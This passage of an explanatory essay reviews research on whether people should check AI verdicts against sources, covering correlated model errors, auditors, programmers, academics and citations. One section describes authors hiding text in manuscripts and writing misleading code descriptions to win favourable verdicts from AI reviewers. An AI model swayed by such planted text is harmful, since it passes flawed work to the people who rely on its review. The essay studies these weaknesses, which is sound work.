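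Choosing models from different families did little to reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. The test used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy made a bigger difference, so the manager should probably choose the most accurate second model available, even if it comes from the same developer. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among models that are individually accurate, and among models from the same developer.

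The pairs of opposites suggest a simple test that doesn't require the source. A model that accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, so the manager could ask in a separate chat whether the auditors left any controls untested. If the model endorses that claim too, its first endorsement is weak evidence. A consistent answer is much less informative, because a model can accept the false claim and reject the true one. Depending on the models and the data, between 22% and 70% of the shared errors in written verdicts were of this kind, and no test for contradictions could have exposed them.

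Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to asking whether a source supports a claim. The standard was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the nine votes carried about as much information as

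9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. When the verdict was unanimous it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right in 99.99% of such cases. (The sample deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.) The best single model did as well as the panel.

A different type of verifier may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of AI judge, even at a high effort setting. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes treating a panel's approval as provisional where the risk of a shared error is high, and checking those claims against a source.

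### When the model takes the document's word for it

Two models that agree may both have accepted the same assurance. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models whether functions written in C or C++ had a security flaw, and supplied notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes contained a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and others contained a false alarm that an existing check was missing. The models were given the code, so they could have checked either kind of note against it.

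The models checked alarms more carefully than assurances. False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the safety check and found it. Liu and Gao found the same asymmetry when they repeated the test on seven new models.

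Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Having a model compare each note with the code in a separate step and then showing it which notes had failed worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

A model asked whether auditors tested every control might cite the summary's assurance that they did as evidence, without comparing it with the appendix. Liu and Gao tested single functions, not audit reports, but their results suggest that the manager would do better to ask the model to list the test result for each control before asking whether the summary is right.

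Wording can make an assurance more persuasive. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with a short note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right without it. In the five open-weight models, the most hesitant wording had the least effect and the most authoritative wording had the most. The models could not look anything up, so they had some reason to defer to a source, and they might have resisted more if they had been given the full document. But a document's author chooses its wording and may want a favourable verdict.

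### Documents written to win over the verifier

Some authors hide text in research manuscripts where human readers are unlikely to notice it, hoping that an AI reviewer will process it and review the paper favourably. Programmers can mislead AI code reviewers in a similar way, through the comments and descriptions that accompany code. Liu and Gao describe a study in which misleading descriptions got 32 of 33 real security flaws past AI reviewers. Cruder attempts can backfire by arousing suspicion. In another study, of 100 code samples, planted comments had no significant effect on leading models.

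The earlier calculations with Bayes' rule assumed that a model passes a fixed share of wrong claims. Manipulation breaks that assumption, because the suppliers with the most to hide have the most reason to increase the share of their wrong claims that pass. An error rate measured on honest documents could be far too low for the few reports that matter most. A second model helps little if it processes the same file and is vulnerable to the same manipulation. A manager who opens the appendix would still see nine untested controls, whatever else the file contains.

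### When deferring beats checking by hand

Some AI verifiers make fewer mistakes than people do. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built a model that searches the web for evidence about a sentence and decides whether the sentence is accurate. On 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models, it was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online, who could do their own research, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. Someone who overruled the model whenever their own research disagreed with it would usually have replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one.

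Si and colleagues' participants were in a similar position. They were right 74% of the time with the model's explanation, while the model itself was right 78% of the time. They would have done slightly better by always agreeing with the model, even though agreeing when it is wrong counts as over-reliance.

The manager may also be less reliable than the model at finding errors. In the earlier example, a careful reading of the report found an error 80% of the time. The seven models in the court-decision study caught about 96% of the descriptions that contradicted the decision. If the manager's model is that good and has processed the appendix, the manager should hesitate to overrule it after finding nothing in the report. Checking may still catch some of the errors that the model misses, unless those are also the hardest for a person to see.

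Jain and colleagues found a set of sentences on which people did add something. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of people 71.3%. On the rest, the published figures imply that the model was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%. Using people's verdicts for only the 280 uncertain sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is the cut-off policy described earlier, with human research as the costly check. (The researchers chose the cut-off on the same sentences, which probably flatters the result a little.)

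The researchers then tested what to show people who were judging the uncertain sentences. Showing search results and quotations, without the model's opinion, raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the model's hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority votes from people who saw only the evidence.

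*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. The model's suggestions raised human accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, and made no significant difference when it was wrong.

The AI verifier's advantage over people changed over time. When Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, individuals working alone were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. On the uncertain sentences, the search results and quotations no longer helped them, and the model's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than working alone.

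## Do auditors, programmers and researchers judge better than lay users?

Nobody appears to have tested whether auditors, programmers and researchers open the source more often when an AI model is wrong than when it is right. Most experiments with professionals measure something related, such as how much weight they give to a model's advice. We might expect these professionals to judge better than lay users, because they know things that crowd workers don't and they check claims for a living. The raters in Google DeepMind's study got better at judging sentences with practice.

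### Auditors and work they did not do themselves

An auditor's sources are the client's records, such as invoices, contracts, bank confirmations and system logs. Checking one item can take a few minutes if the document is already on file, or days if the auditor has to ask the client for it.

The experiment that comes closest to measuring an auditor's checking decision did not involve AI. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes how Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby gave 173 audit practitioners the results of a data test on a company's sales. Most of the data looked consistent, but an inconsistency in one part raised the possibility of fraud. The researchers told one group that it had helped develop the test and a second group that it had inherited the test. A third group inherited the test with a memo on how its developers had built it.

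Of those who had supposedly developed the test, 54% said the red flag needed more work, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it without the memo and 34% of those who had inherited it with the memo. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 8-percentage-point difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, although the researchers conclude from their full analysis that the memo helps.

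Auditors always inherit an AI model's verdict in this sense, because they didn't do the work behind it. They may therefore follow up less on a model's verdicts, but this experiment can't confirm that. It also can't show which group was better at recognising problems, because every participant saw a red flag. Those who had developed the test may have been readier to ask for more work whether or not there was a red flag.

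*Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism* (Peters, 2022) reports an experiment in which auditors were less sceptical of work done by an automated tool than of the same work done by a member of their team. Encouraging auditors to think of counterarguments reduced the problem. Peters found no evidence that the loss of vigilance carried over to later tasks.

### When auditors discount good advice

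Other researchers have found auditors relying on AI too little. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate of a hard-to-calculate value. Auditors proposed smaller corrections to the client's figure when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The difference was largest when the client had used relatively objective inputs.

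Auditors may accept AI output that makes their job easier and discount output that makes it harder, which would reconcile these results. A tool that has done the auditor's work saves effort, while a system that contradicts the client creates more work and possibly a dispute. The code-reviewing models described earlier showed a similar pattern, accepting assurances more readily than warnings. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two experiments differed in other ways.

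Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, offer another explanation: experienced auditors discount AI when it threatens their sense of competence. They asked highly experienced auditors to write about either their strongest or their weakest professional skills. The weakest were often digital. The auditors then assessed a client's discount rate, which is used to convert future income into a present value. A valuation specialist always pointed out that the rate was aggressive, and the only difference was how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

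Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI, and thought the specialist less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not show this effect. In a second experiment, auditors who had reflected on their strengths gave advice that relied heavily on AI more weight than a neutral group did.

Peecher and colleagues recommend the exercise to audit firms. But the specialist in their experiments was always right, so anything that made auditors more receptive also made them more accurate. The exercise might also make them more likely to accept bad advice. The experiments show a change in bias but don't measure sensitivity.

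The amount of detail in the advice also seems to matter. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) found that auditors showed signs of discounting a system's evidence when its explanation was less specific. Auditors with a vague explanation have less to think through and may fall back on their general opinion of machines.

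### What financial executives do with AI audit evidence

Auditors' clients also have to decide whether to act on AI output. *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) summarises an experiment that Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie published in 2024. The participants were 115 financial executives, 62% of them chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. They had to value a patent for a fictitious company, using background information and an auditor's estimate.

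The researchers divided the executives into four groups, varying whether the company used human valuation specialists or an AI system for its own reporting, and whether the auditor's estimate came from a person or an AI system. The executives rated how reasonable the estimate was, from 0 to 10, and then chose a value. The researchers measured how far each executive moved from the company's initial valuation towards the auditor's.

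Executives whose fictitious company used AI moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's estimate of a patent's value when the estimate came from an AI system than when it came from a person. The difference was $1,045,391. Executives whose company used only people rated the AI and human estimates as about equally reasonable.

Executives in an experiment trusted an auditor's AI more when the scenario they read said their own company used AI. The Wisconsin School of Business concludes that managers trust AI, and that those at companies already using it trust it more. This is broader than the experiment supports, because the researchers assigned the company's use of AI, and reading about it is different from having worked with it for years. One possible reason for the result is consistency, since it is awkward for executives to defend their own company's AI while dismissing the auditor's.

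The patent also had no correct value, so greater acceptance of the estimate could have been an improvement or a mistake. The experiment did not measure whether the executives would have asked to see the calculations behind it.

### False references in consulting reports

In 2025 the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte carried out what the Australian government called an "independent assurance review" of its framework for preventing abuse of welfare benefits. According to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*, Deloitte's report cited studies and publications that did not exist, attributed a false quotation to a judge, and included a fake reference to a court decision.

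An expert in welfare law noticed the errors after the report came out. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to refund part of its fee. It also published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model to help produce the report. The government said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Most of these errors would have been quick to find. Searching for a study's title takes about a minute and will usually reveal if the study was invented. Suppose that minute costs the firm 1, the search catches 95% of invented references, and each one that gets through costs the firm 5,000. Checking is then worthwhile when more than about one reference in 5,000 is invented. The false quotation would have taken longer to check, because someone would have had to find the judgment and look for the words.

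The case gives some support to the idea that expertise helps people catch errors, because a specialist noticed what the firm had missed. But Deloitte also employs experts, and whatever review they did before publication was not enough. We also hear only about the errors that someone notices, so we can't use cases like this to estimate how often experts catch them.

KPMG had the same problem as Deloitte. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* describes an investigation by GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text. GPTZero found that 40 of the 45 citations in an October 2025 KPMG report had fake titles. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, but anyone can check them by searching for the titles.

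Scottish Financial Review's *Gen AI will make mistakes, say 72% of accountants* (2026) reports a study for the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland in which about 72% of accounting professionals feared that generative AI could produce errors or reach incorrect decisions. Awareness of this risk doesn't always lead to checking. Accounting Today cites a McKinsey survey of organisations that use generative AI, in which 27% of respondents said employees review all of its output before use, and about as many said employees check a fifth of it or less. The survey doesn't show which outputs people chose to review, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean bad judgement.

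### What audit rules ask for

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of listed companies, holds auditors who use AI to the same evidence standards as those who don't. According to Fieldguide, which sells audit software, an auditor's working papers still have to show what procedure the auditor performed and why the evidence supports the conclusion. A note that a model had confirmed the result would not show either of these.

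Fieldguide also lists what a firm should be able to explain about an AI agent's work, including why the set of records was complete, how the agent selected items, what the preparer did when a figure didn't match, and who approved the conclusion. An explanation of why the records were complete would have helped the manager in the supplier example, because a model may correctly report that every control in a table passed its test when the table leaves out nine controls.

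Going Concern, an accounting news site, reports that the PCAOB set up a research project on whether auditors' growing use of technology calls for new guidance or changes to its standards. Some of the firms the PCAOB consulted said staff could use generative AI for administrative documents and for first drafts of memos and presentations. The board that sets international auditing standards warned of automation bias and over-reliance in 2021, according to ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales.

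These requirements make auditors responsible for the evidence, but a reviewer can still sign off a complete file without opening the documents in it. *Professional Judgment and AI Governance in Audit and Sustainability Assurance* (2026) scores the 2024 transparency reports of the four largest UK audit firms on how they describe their oversight of AI. A firm that describes its process well may still have reviewers who skip the source.

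### Programmers reviewing code with an AI label

Programmers often already have the relevant code on the screen. To check whether a model's description of a function is correct, they can read the function or run a test. Opening the code takes almost no time, but understanding it can take minutes or hours.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software engineers from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The same section carried the label for some engineers and not for others, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

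Engineers spent longer looking at labelled code. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 for one six-line section, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex section of 25 lines. It made little difference for very short and simple sections. Khojah and colleagues also measured how far engineers' eyes jumped between fixation points, since shorter jumps suggest closer, line-by-line reading. The label did not measurably change this distance, so the researchers conclude that engineers spent more time on labelled code without scrutinising it more closely.

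Looking longer may still help. In the Berlin control-room experiments, students who caught a wrong diagnosis had spent longer than usual on each reading. Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of its bugs. In their own experiment, they planted faults in both labelled and unlabelled sections but did not record who found them, so it doesn't show whether the extra seconds helped.

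The label may not have been the only cause. The editor also highlighted labelled sections in colour, which could draw attention whatever the text said. Fourteen of the engineers used the prompt in their review, and some compared it with the code line by line, which takes time. That comparison can reveal that the model failed to follow the prompt, but not that the prompt itself was wrong.

In interviews, 20 of the 32 engineers said they had applied the same standards to all the code. Among the other 12, those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and readability in labelled code, while those who trusted it less looked for faulty logic. Trust may therefore affect what professionals check for as well as whether they check. An engineer who expects an AI model to get the logic right could review its code at length and still miss a logical error.

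### Explanations in AI-assisted code review

An "AI-generated" label shows where code came from but does not endorse it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each of nine real proposals to change a Python project. Participants reviewed all nine and decided whether to accept each one. The researchers recruited 34 people online, of whom about half worked as developers and eight were students.

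| What reviewers saw | Agreed with the AI | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Average time per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 66.7% | 3.4 | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and review comments | 89.2% | 3.8 | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, comments and explanations linked to the code | 77.5% | 4.0 | 166 seconds |

In Gao and colleagues' study, the AI's recommendation always matched what the project's maintainers had decided, so by that standard every disagreement with the AI was a mistake. The data therefore don't support their suggestion that the fullest explanations led people to scrutinise the AI more, and that people's disagreement may reflect better-calibrated trust. If the full explanations did prompt more scrutiny, it made people less accurate. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was also not statistically significant after correction, and a flaw in the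 random assignment meant that some proposals appeared more often with one kind than another.

The clearest result is that people agreed with the AI more often when it gave reasons for its verdict. When it gave only a verdict, they rejected a third of its recommendations, which is substantial under-reliance. In the CSIRO experiment, the explanation was just as persuasive when the AI was wrong, but we can't tell whether these reasons would have been if the AI had been wrong here.

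Some reviewers can't have read much of the comments, which averaged 320 words and would take more than a minute to read. The fastest decision with comments took 12 seconds. The researchers rightly kept all reviewers in the analysis.

Programmers seem to want AI help most with code they don't know. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten staff at the Swedish company WirelessCar reviewed two real changes to its software. For one, an AI assistant summarised the change and raised possible problems at the start, and for the other it only answered questions. Participants generally preferred the first version, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, although some worried about false alarms. While it is reasonable to want help with unfamiliar code, that is also where a wrong summary is hardest to recognise. The study did not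 measure how many errors participants caught.

### Reports of security flaws that do not exist

Software maintainers also receive reports from strangers who claim to have found a security flaw. To check one, a maintainer has to trace how data moves through the program or test an example attack. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, describe how AI has made this harder. A clear, well-organised report used to suggest that its author had done careful work. Now anyone can use AI to generate such a report, including an invented path through the code.

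The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, paid people who reported real flaws. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports were what Ding and colleagues call AI slop, fluent but without technical substance, and only about 5% were valid. In January 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the payments would end, to remove the incentive for poorly supported reports.

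These figures also imply that about three-quarters of the reports were neither valid nor identified as slop. Some of these may have been AI-generated without anyone noticing, but people submitted bad reports before chatbots existed, so AI was probably only part of the problem.

The manager risks accepting one of the few wrong endorsements, whereas the maintainers risk dismissing one of the few reports that describe a real flaw. If 5% of reports are valid and a thorough check costs 200, checking every report is worthwhile when a missed flaw would cost more than 4,000, as a flaw in widely used software easily could. Maintainers may therefore be right to check nearly every report, even though 19 in 20 turn out to be wrong. Better judgement would help only if they had a reliable clue about which reports to skip, and the quality of the writing is no longer a reliable clue.

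Searching public records does not always show whether a flaw is new. Ding and colleagues point out that developers often fix flaws without announcing them. If a model reports one of these old flaws as new, a search won't reveal the mistake. Asking for an example attack that works on the current version is a better test, because it moves much of the work of checking to the person making the claim. No experiment seems to have measured how well maintainers choose which reports to investigate.

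### How academics check

For a researcher, the source may be a paper, a dataset or the code behind a result. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics use chatbots for half an hour on tasks from their own research, such as finding papers or summarising one. The academics thought aloud as they worked. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that the study was about verification, so their behaviour was closer to normal than in most experiments.

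Participants often checked when something clashed with what they knew. One noticed that a chatbot had merged two items in a list, and another thought a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors. A bold statement without a reference also prompted checks, as did past experience with invented references. Several participants were stricter about anything they planned to publish.

Other circumstances discouraged checking. One participant who wanted ideas for a research proposal did not care where they came from. Six put off verification until they needed to use the information in their work. That can be efficient, since many claims are never used, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the verification may never happen. Six noticed inaccuracies and ignored them. One of them saw that a chatbot had confused two versions of GPT-4 and decided that it didn't matter for the task. That decision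 could well be right under the checking rule, because L was small.

A successful check could also lead people to check too little afterwards. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations in the past, looked up a quotation and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant accepted it as correct and did not check the next two quotations. But one success is weak evidence, since someone who has found one bad quotation in five should still expect about one in six to be bad after finding one more good one. And a quotation that joins parts of two sentences arguably should have failed the check.

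To check, participants opened links, looked for papers in Google Scholar, searched within documents, and looked up authors' publications. Some asked the chatbot for better sources or consulted a second chatbot. One participant asked ChatGPT for a worked example of a formula, then recalculated the values in a programming tool.

These checks failed in several ways. Links led to missing or wrong pages. One participant asked three times for sources and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Another opened a page where a research tool had wrongly labelled a paper as a systematic review, and discarded the paper because of the label. The paper might have been useful, but an experiment that counts only missed errors would not detect this loss.

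Searching within a document worked poorly when the chatbot had reworded the original. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then removed "theory" and found the passage. Someone who stopped after the first search might have concluded that the chatbot had made up the idea.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues report examples, not the share of checks that succeeded. They also note that they missed most quick decisions not to verify, because participants didn't mention them. The study is good evidence of what can prompt a check and how a check can go wrong, but it can't show how often researchers check wrong claims compared with right ones.

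*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested eight machine-learning researchers on an AI-written paper containing planted false claims. Four had an AI tool for auditing the paper's claims, and the other four had the code but no AI tools. The participants already knew to look for errors, so the test only compares two ways of finding them. With four people in each group, only a very large difference would be convincing.

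### How much expertise protects

Expertise should help in two ways. Experts can tell that something is missing, and they know where to look. For ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms* (2025), Helen Pierpoint, who specialises in auditing, asked three chatbots to assess the risks in an invented company's accounts. Copilot produced a full report in under 20 seconds but did not treat the way the company recorded revenue as a risk. Auditing standards presume that it is a significant fraud risk. A lay reader would have had nothing to click on, because the error was an omission. (Newer models may not make this mistake.)

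Knowing where to look also makes checking worthwhile at lower error rates. Suppose an auditor can find the right table in the supplier's report in ten minutes, at a cost of 25, and catches 95% of errors. With 5,000 at stake, the auditor should check when an endorsement has more than about a 0.5% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for the manager. If 2% of endorsements are wrong, the auditor should check the source, while the manager should accept the endorsement without checking. An expert who checks only as often as a lay user may therefore be making worse decisions than the lay user.

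But the auditor may have more valuable work to do in those ten minutes. At 2%, the check saves 95 on average, so it isn't worthwhile if other work would bring in more than that.

Familiarity can also lead experts to accept an answer without checking it. Some of the academics verified claims about papers they knew and accepted summaries of papers they didn't, which suggests that knowledge prompts doubt. But others accepted an answer because it mentioned authors and concepts they recognised, much as familiarity made lay users readier to accept a chatbot's answer whether it was right or wrong. Expert judgement seems to depend on knowing enough to notice the particular error. An expert who knows the subject but not the document may find the answer familiar and still have no way to notice that nine controls are missing from a test.

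The academic sample is also a weak test of whether experts judge better. Eleven of the 16 academics were doctoral students, and ten had worked on their topic for a year or less.

In a study described in CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs*, novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it, but experienced auditors with AI did best. However, the task was to come up with risks, and people can be good at that without being good at rejecting a model's wrong answers.

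Expertise may also become scarcer if AI takes over the work through which people acquire it. Holmstrom and Peters note in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* that auditors develop their judgement partly through early-career tasks that are easy to automate. They have proposed experiments to test whether using AI for one task lowers auditors' motivation and the quality of their judgement on the next. If it does, how well today's experienced auditors check may not predict how well their successors will.

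A registered trial, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, may come closer to measuring how professionals decide whether to check. The researchers plan to test how describing work as AI-made affects the way human resources and finance professionals review it. They expect a sample of about 790, far larger than those in the software and research studies, and plan to balance the groups by how often people review others' work and how often they use AI.

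## Do citations and displayed evidence lead people to the source?

Suppose the model tells the manager that the audit report supports the sentence about the 212 controls, and adds a link. A link that opens the right page of the appendix cuts the cost of checking from 200 to perhaps 10 on the manager's earlier figures. But any link can also make the answer look already checked, which lowers the manager's estimate of p even if the endorsement is no more likely to be right.

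A good link lowers the cost of checking, which should usually matter more than the reassurance it gives. Suppose a manager thinks that 4% of endorsements are wrong. Without the link, a check saves 160 on average and costs 200, so the manager should accept the endorsement. If the link reassures the manager enough to lower that estimate to 1%, a check saves only 40 on average, but it now costs 10, so the manager should open the page. A link to the cover of a 140-page report barely changes the cost, so its main effect may be reassurance.

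Trusting an answer more when it has citations can be reasonable, since such answers may be right more often. To separate the reassurance citations give from the easier checking they allow, researchers have to assign citations at random, include some bad ones, and record which sources people open.

### What citations do to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to pages that a web search had found for that answer, while others got citations to pages from other people's questions. The citations appeared only as numbers, and hovering over a number showed the page's address.

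People gave answers with citations higher trust ratings than answers without them, but five citations did no better than one. People were randomly assigned to see citations or not, so the citations caused the higher ratings. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but the direct comparison they describe does not show this. Answers whose random citations people had inspected averaged 7.55 for trust, and answers without citations averaged 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance.

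Participants hovered over a citation for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Those who never hovered could not have told a random citation from a valid one, because both appeared as numbers. If the difference in trust is real, it must come from the minority who hovered, some of whom may have become warier of later answers. Hovering is also less than checking the source, because the address it reveals doesn't show whether the page supports the claim.

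Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had hovered over. The researchers expected this, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But participants chose when to hover, so this result is only a correlation. They may have looked because they already doubted the answer, or started to doubt it after seeing an irrelevant web address. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave around ten, which makes all these results look more certain than they are.

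### One bad link among good ones

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 Americans. Participants read Google's AI-written answers to nine queries, on subjects from gun control to vaccines. One group saw clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The main analysis gives p < .001, but it has the same weakness as the analysis above. When the researchers reshuffled the group assignments to see how often chance alone would produce such a difference, p was .03, so the effect is probably real, though tiny.

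For seven of the queries, Li and Aral also prepared a version of the answer in which one reference was broken or irrelevant. Each participant in the references group saw three of these. The bad reference changed trust by −0.02 points (95% interval about −0.05 to 0.01). Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid. Their design supports only the narrower conclusion that people hardly react to one bad reference when the others are sound. In the ChatGPT experiment every citation was random, which may be why those participants did react.

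Google's own answer on how governments fight inflation included increasing spending and cutting taxes, which are ways to fight deflation, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding references raised trust in this answer too, although the title alone should have made a reader suspicious.

Showing references caused people to spend about six seconds longer on each answer and click 0.33 more times per page. The click count includes clicks on the rating questions, so it doesn't show how many people opened a reference. Even if every extra click was on a reference, that would be about one reference click for every three answers.

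Participants who trusted an answer more also clicked slightly more and spent slightly less time on it, which Li and Aral suggest may reflect less critical evaluation. These are correlations, and trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in either clicks or time spent.

### Explanations, sources and wrong answers

Neither experiment shows whether citations help people reject wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people, who each answered eight questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from a fictional AI model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer included an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. They told participants they could open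 the links but asked them not to run their own searches.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Opened a source, right answers | Opened a source, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | – | – |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | – | – |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.0% | 22.1% |

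Without sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This was because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer whether it was right or wrong, which is a change in bias. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, which is a gain in sensitivity. The gain was modest, since people who had sources but no explanation still followed 68% of the wrong answers.

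Which display works best depends on how often the model is wrong. Half its answers were wrong here, and people were right 53% of the time with sources alone, 52% with both sources and an explanation, and 48% with an explanation alone. If only 10% were wrong, and people's rates of agreement with right and wrong answers each stayed the same, they would be right 69%, 74% and 72% of the time, compared with 90% if they agreed with every answer.

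Participants did not open sources more often when the answer was wrong. In the two conditions with sources, they opened at least one for 26.6% of right answers and 25.0% of wrong ones, so their checking discrimination was −1.6 percentage points, or effectively zero. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened one every time they could. Most therefore seem to have followed a fixed habit, like the participants in the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

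Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave people a visible clue to the error. For example, the explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live there, but the populations it listed, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers that came with these contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

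That difference is weaker evidence than the effect of sources. The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, and the three questions where they occurred may have been easier anyway. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so we don't know whether one would also have led people to reject right answers. People could spot the contradiction without clicking anything, but about seven in ten still accepted the wrong answer.

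### How sources can help when few people open them

Sources reduced over-reliance even though people opened them for only about a quarter of answers. When Theta was wrong, people were right 27% of the time with sources and 19.5% without. Those with sources were right 37.0% of the time when they opened one and 24.2% when they didn't.

If the people who opened sources would have been right 19.5% of the time without them, like everyone else, then opened sources account for about 4.4 points of the gain and unopened ones for about 3.5. This split is rough because participants chose when to click, and those who did may have been more careful or known more to begin with.

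Unopened sources could have helped because their full web addresses were visible, and an address may hint at what the page contains. Kim and colleagues suggest that sources may encourage slower, more careful thinking. But people who left the sources closed spent 1.08 minutes on a question, hardly more than the 1.02-minute average without sources. People who clicked took 2.11 minutes and accounted for nearly all the extra time. The benefit of unopened sources could also be due to chance, since the gap between 24.2% and 19.5% is small for a sample of this size.

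Opening a source often didn't help either. The pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but people who opened at least one still followed the wrong answer 63% of the time. So d in the checking rule was at most 37%, and lower if some people would have been right without opening a page. Those who followed the wrong answer may have opened a page that lacked the relevant fact, or skimmed past it, as some of the Berlin students did with their instrument readings.

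In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until the sources revealed the mistake. Across the study, when ChatGPT was wrong and participants checked sources, they ended up with the right answer in seven cases and kept its wrong answer in four.

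In the larger experiment, when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources also raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. It cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. People were right somewhat more often with sources, but those who were still wrong may have been less inclined to keep looking.

### Evidence in the same window

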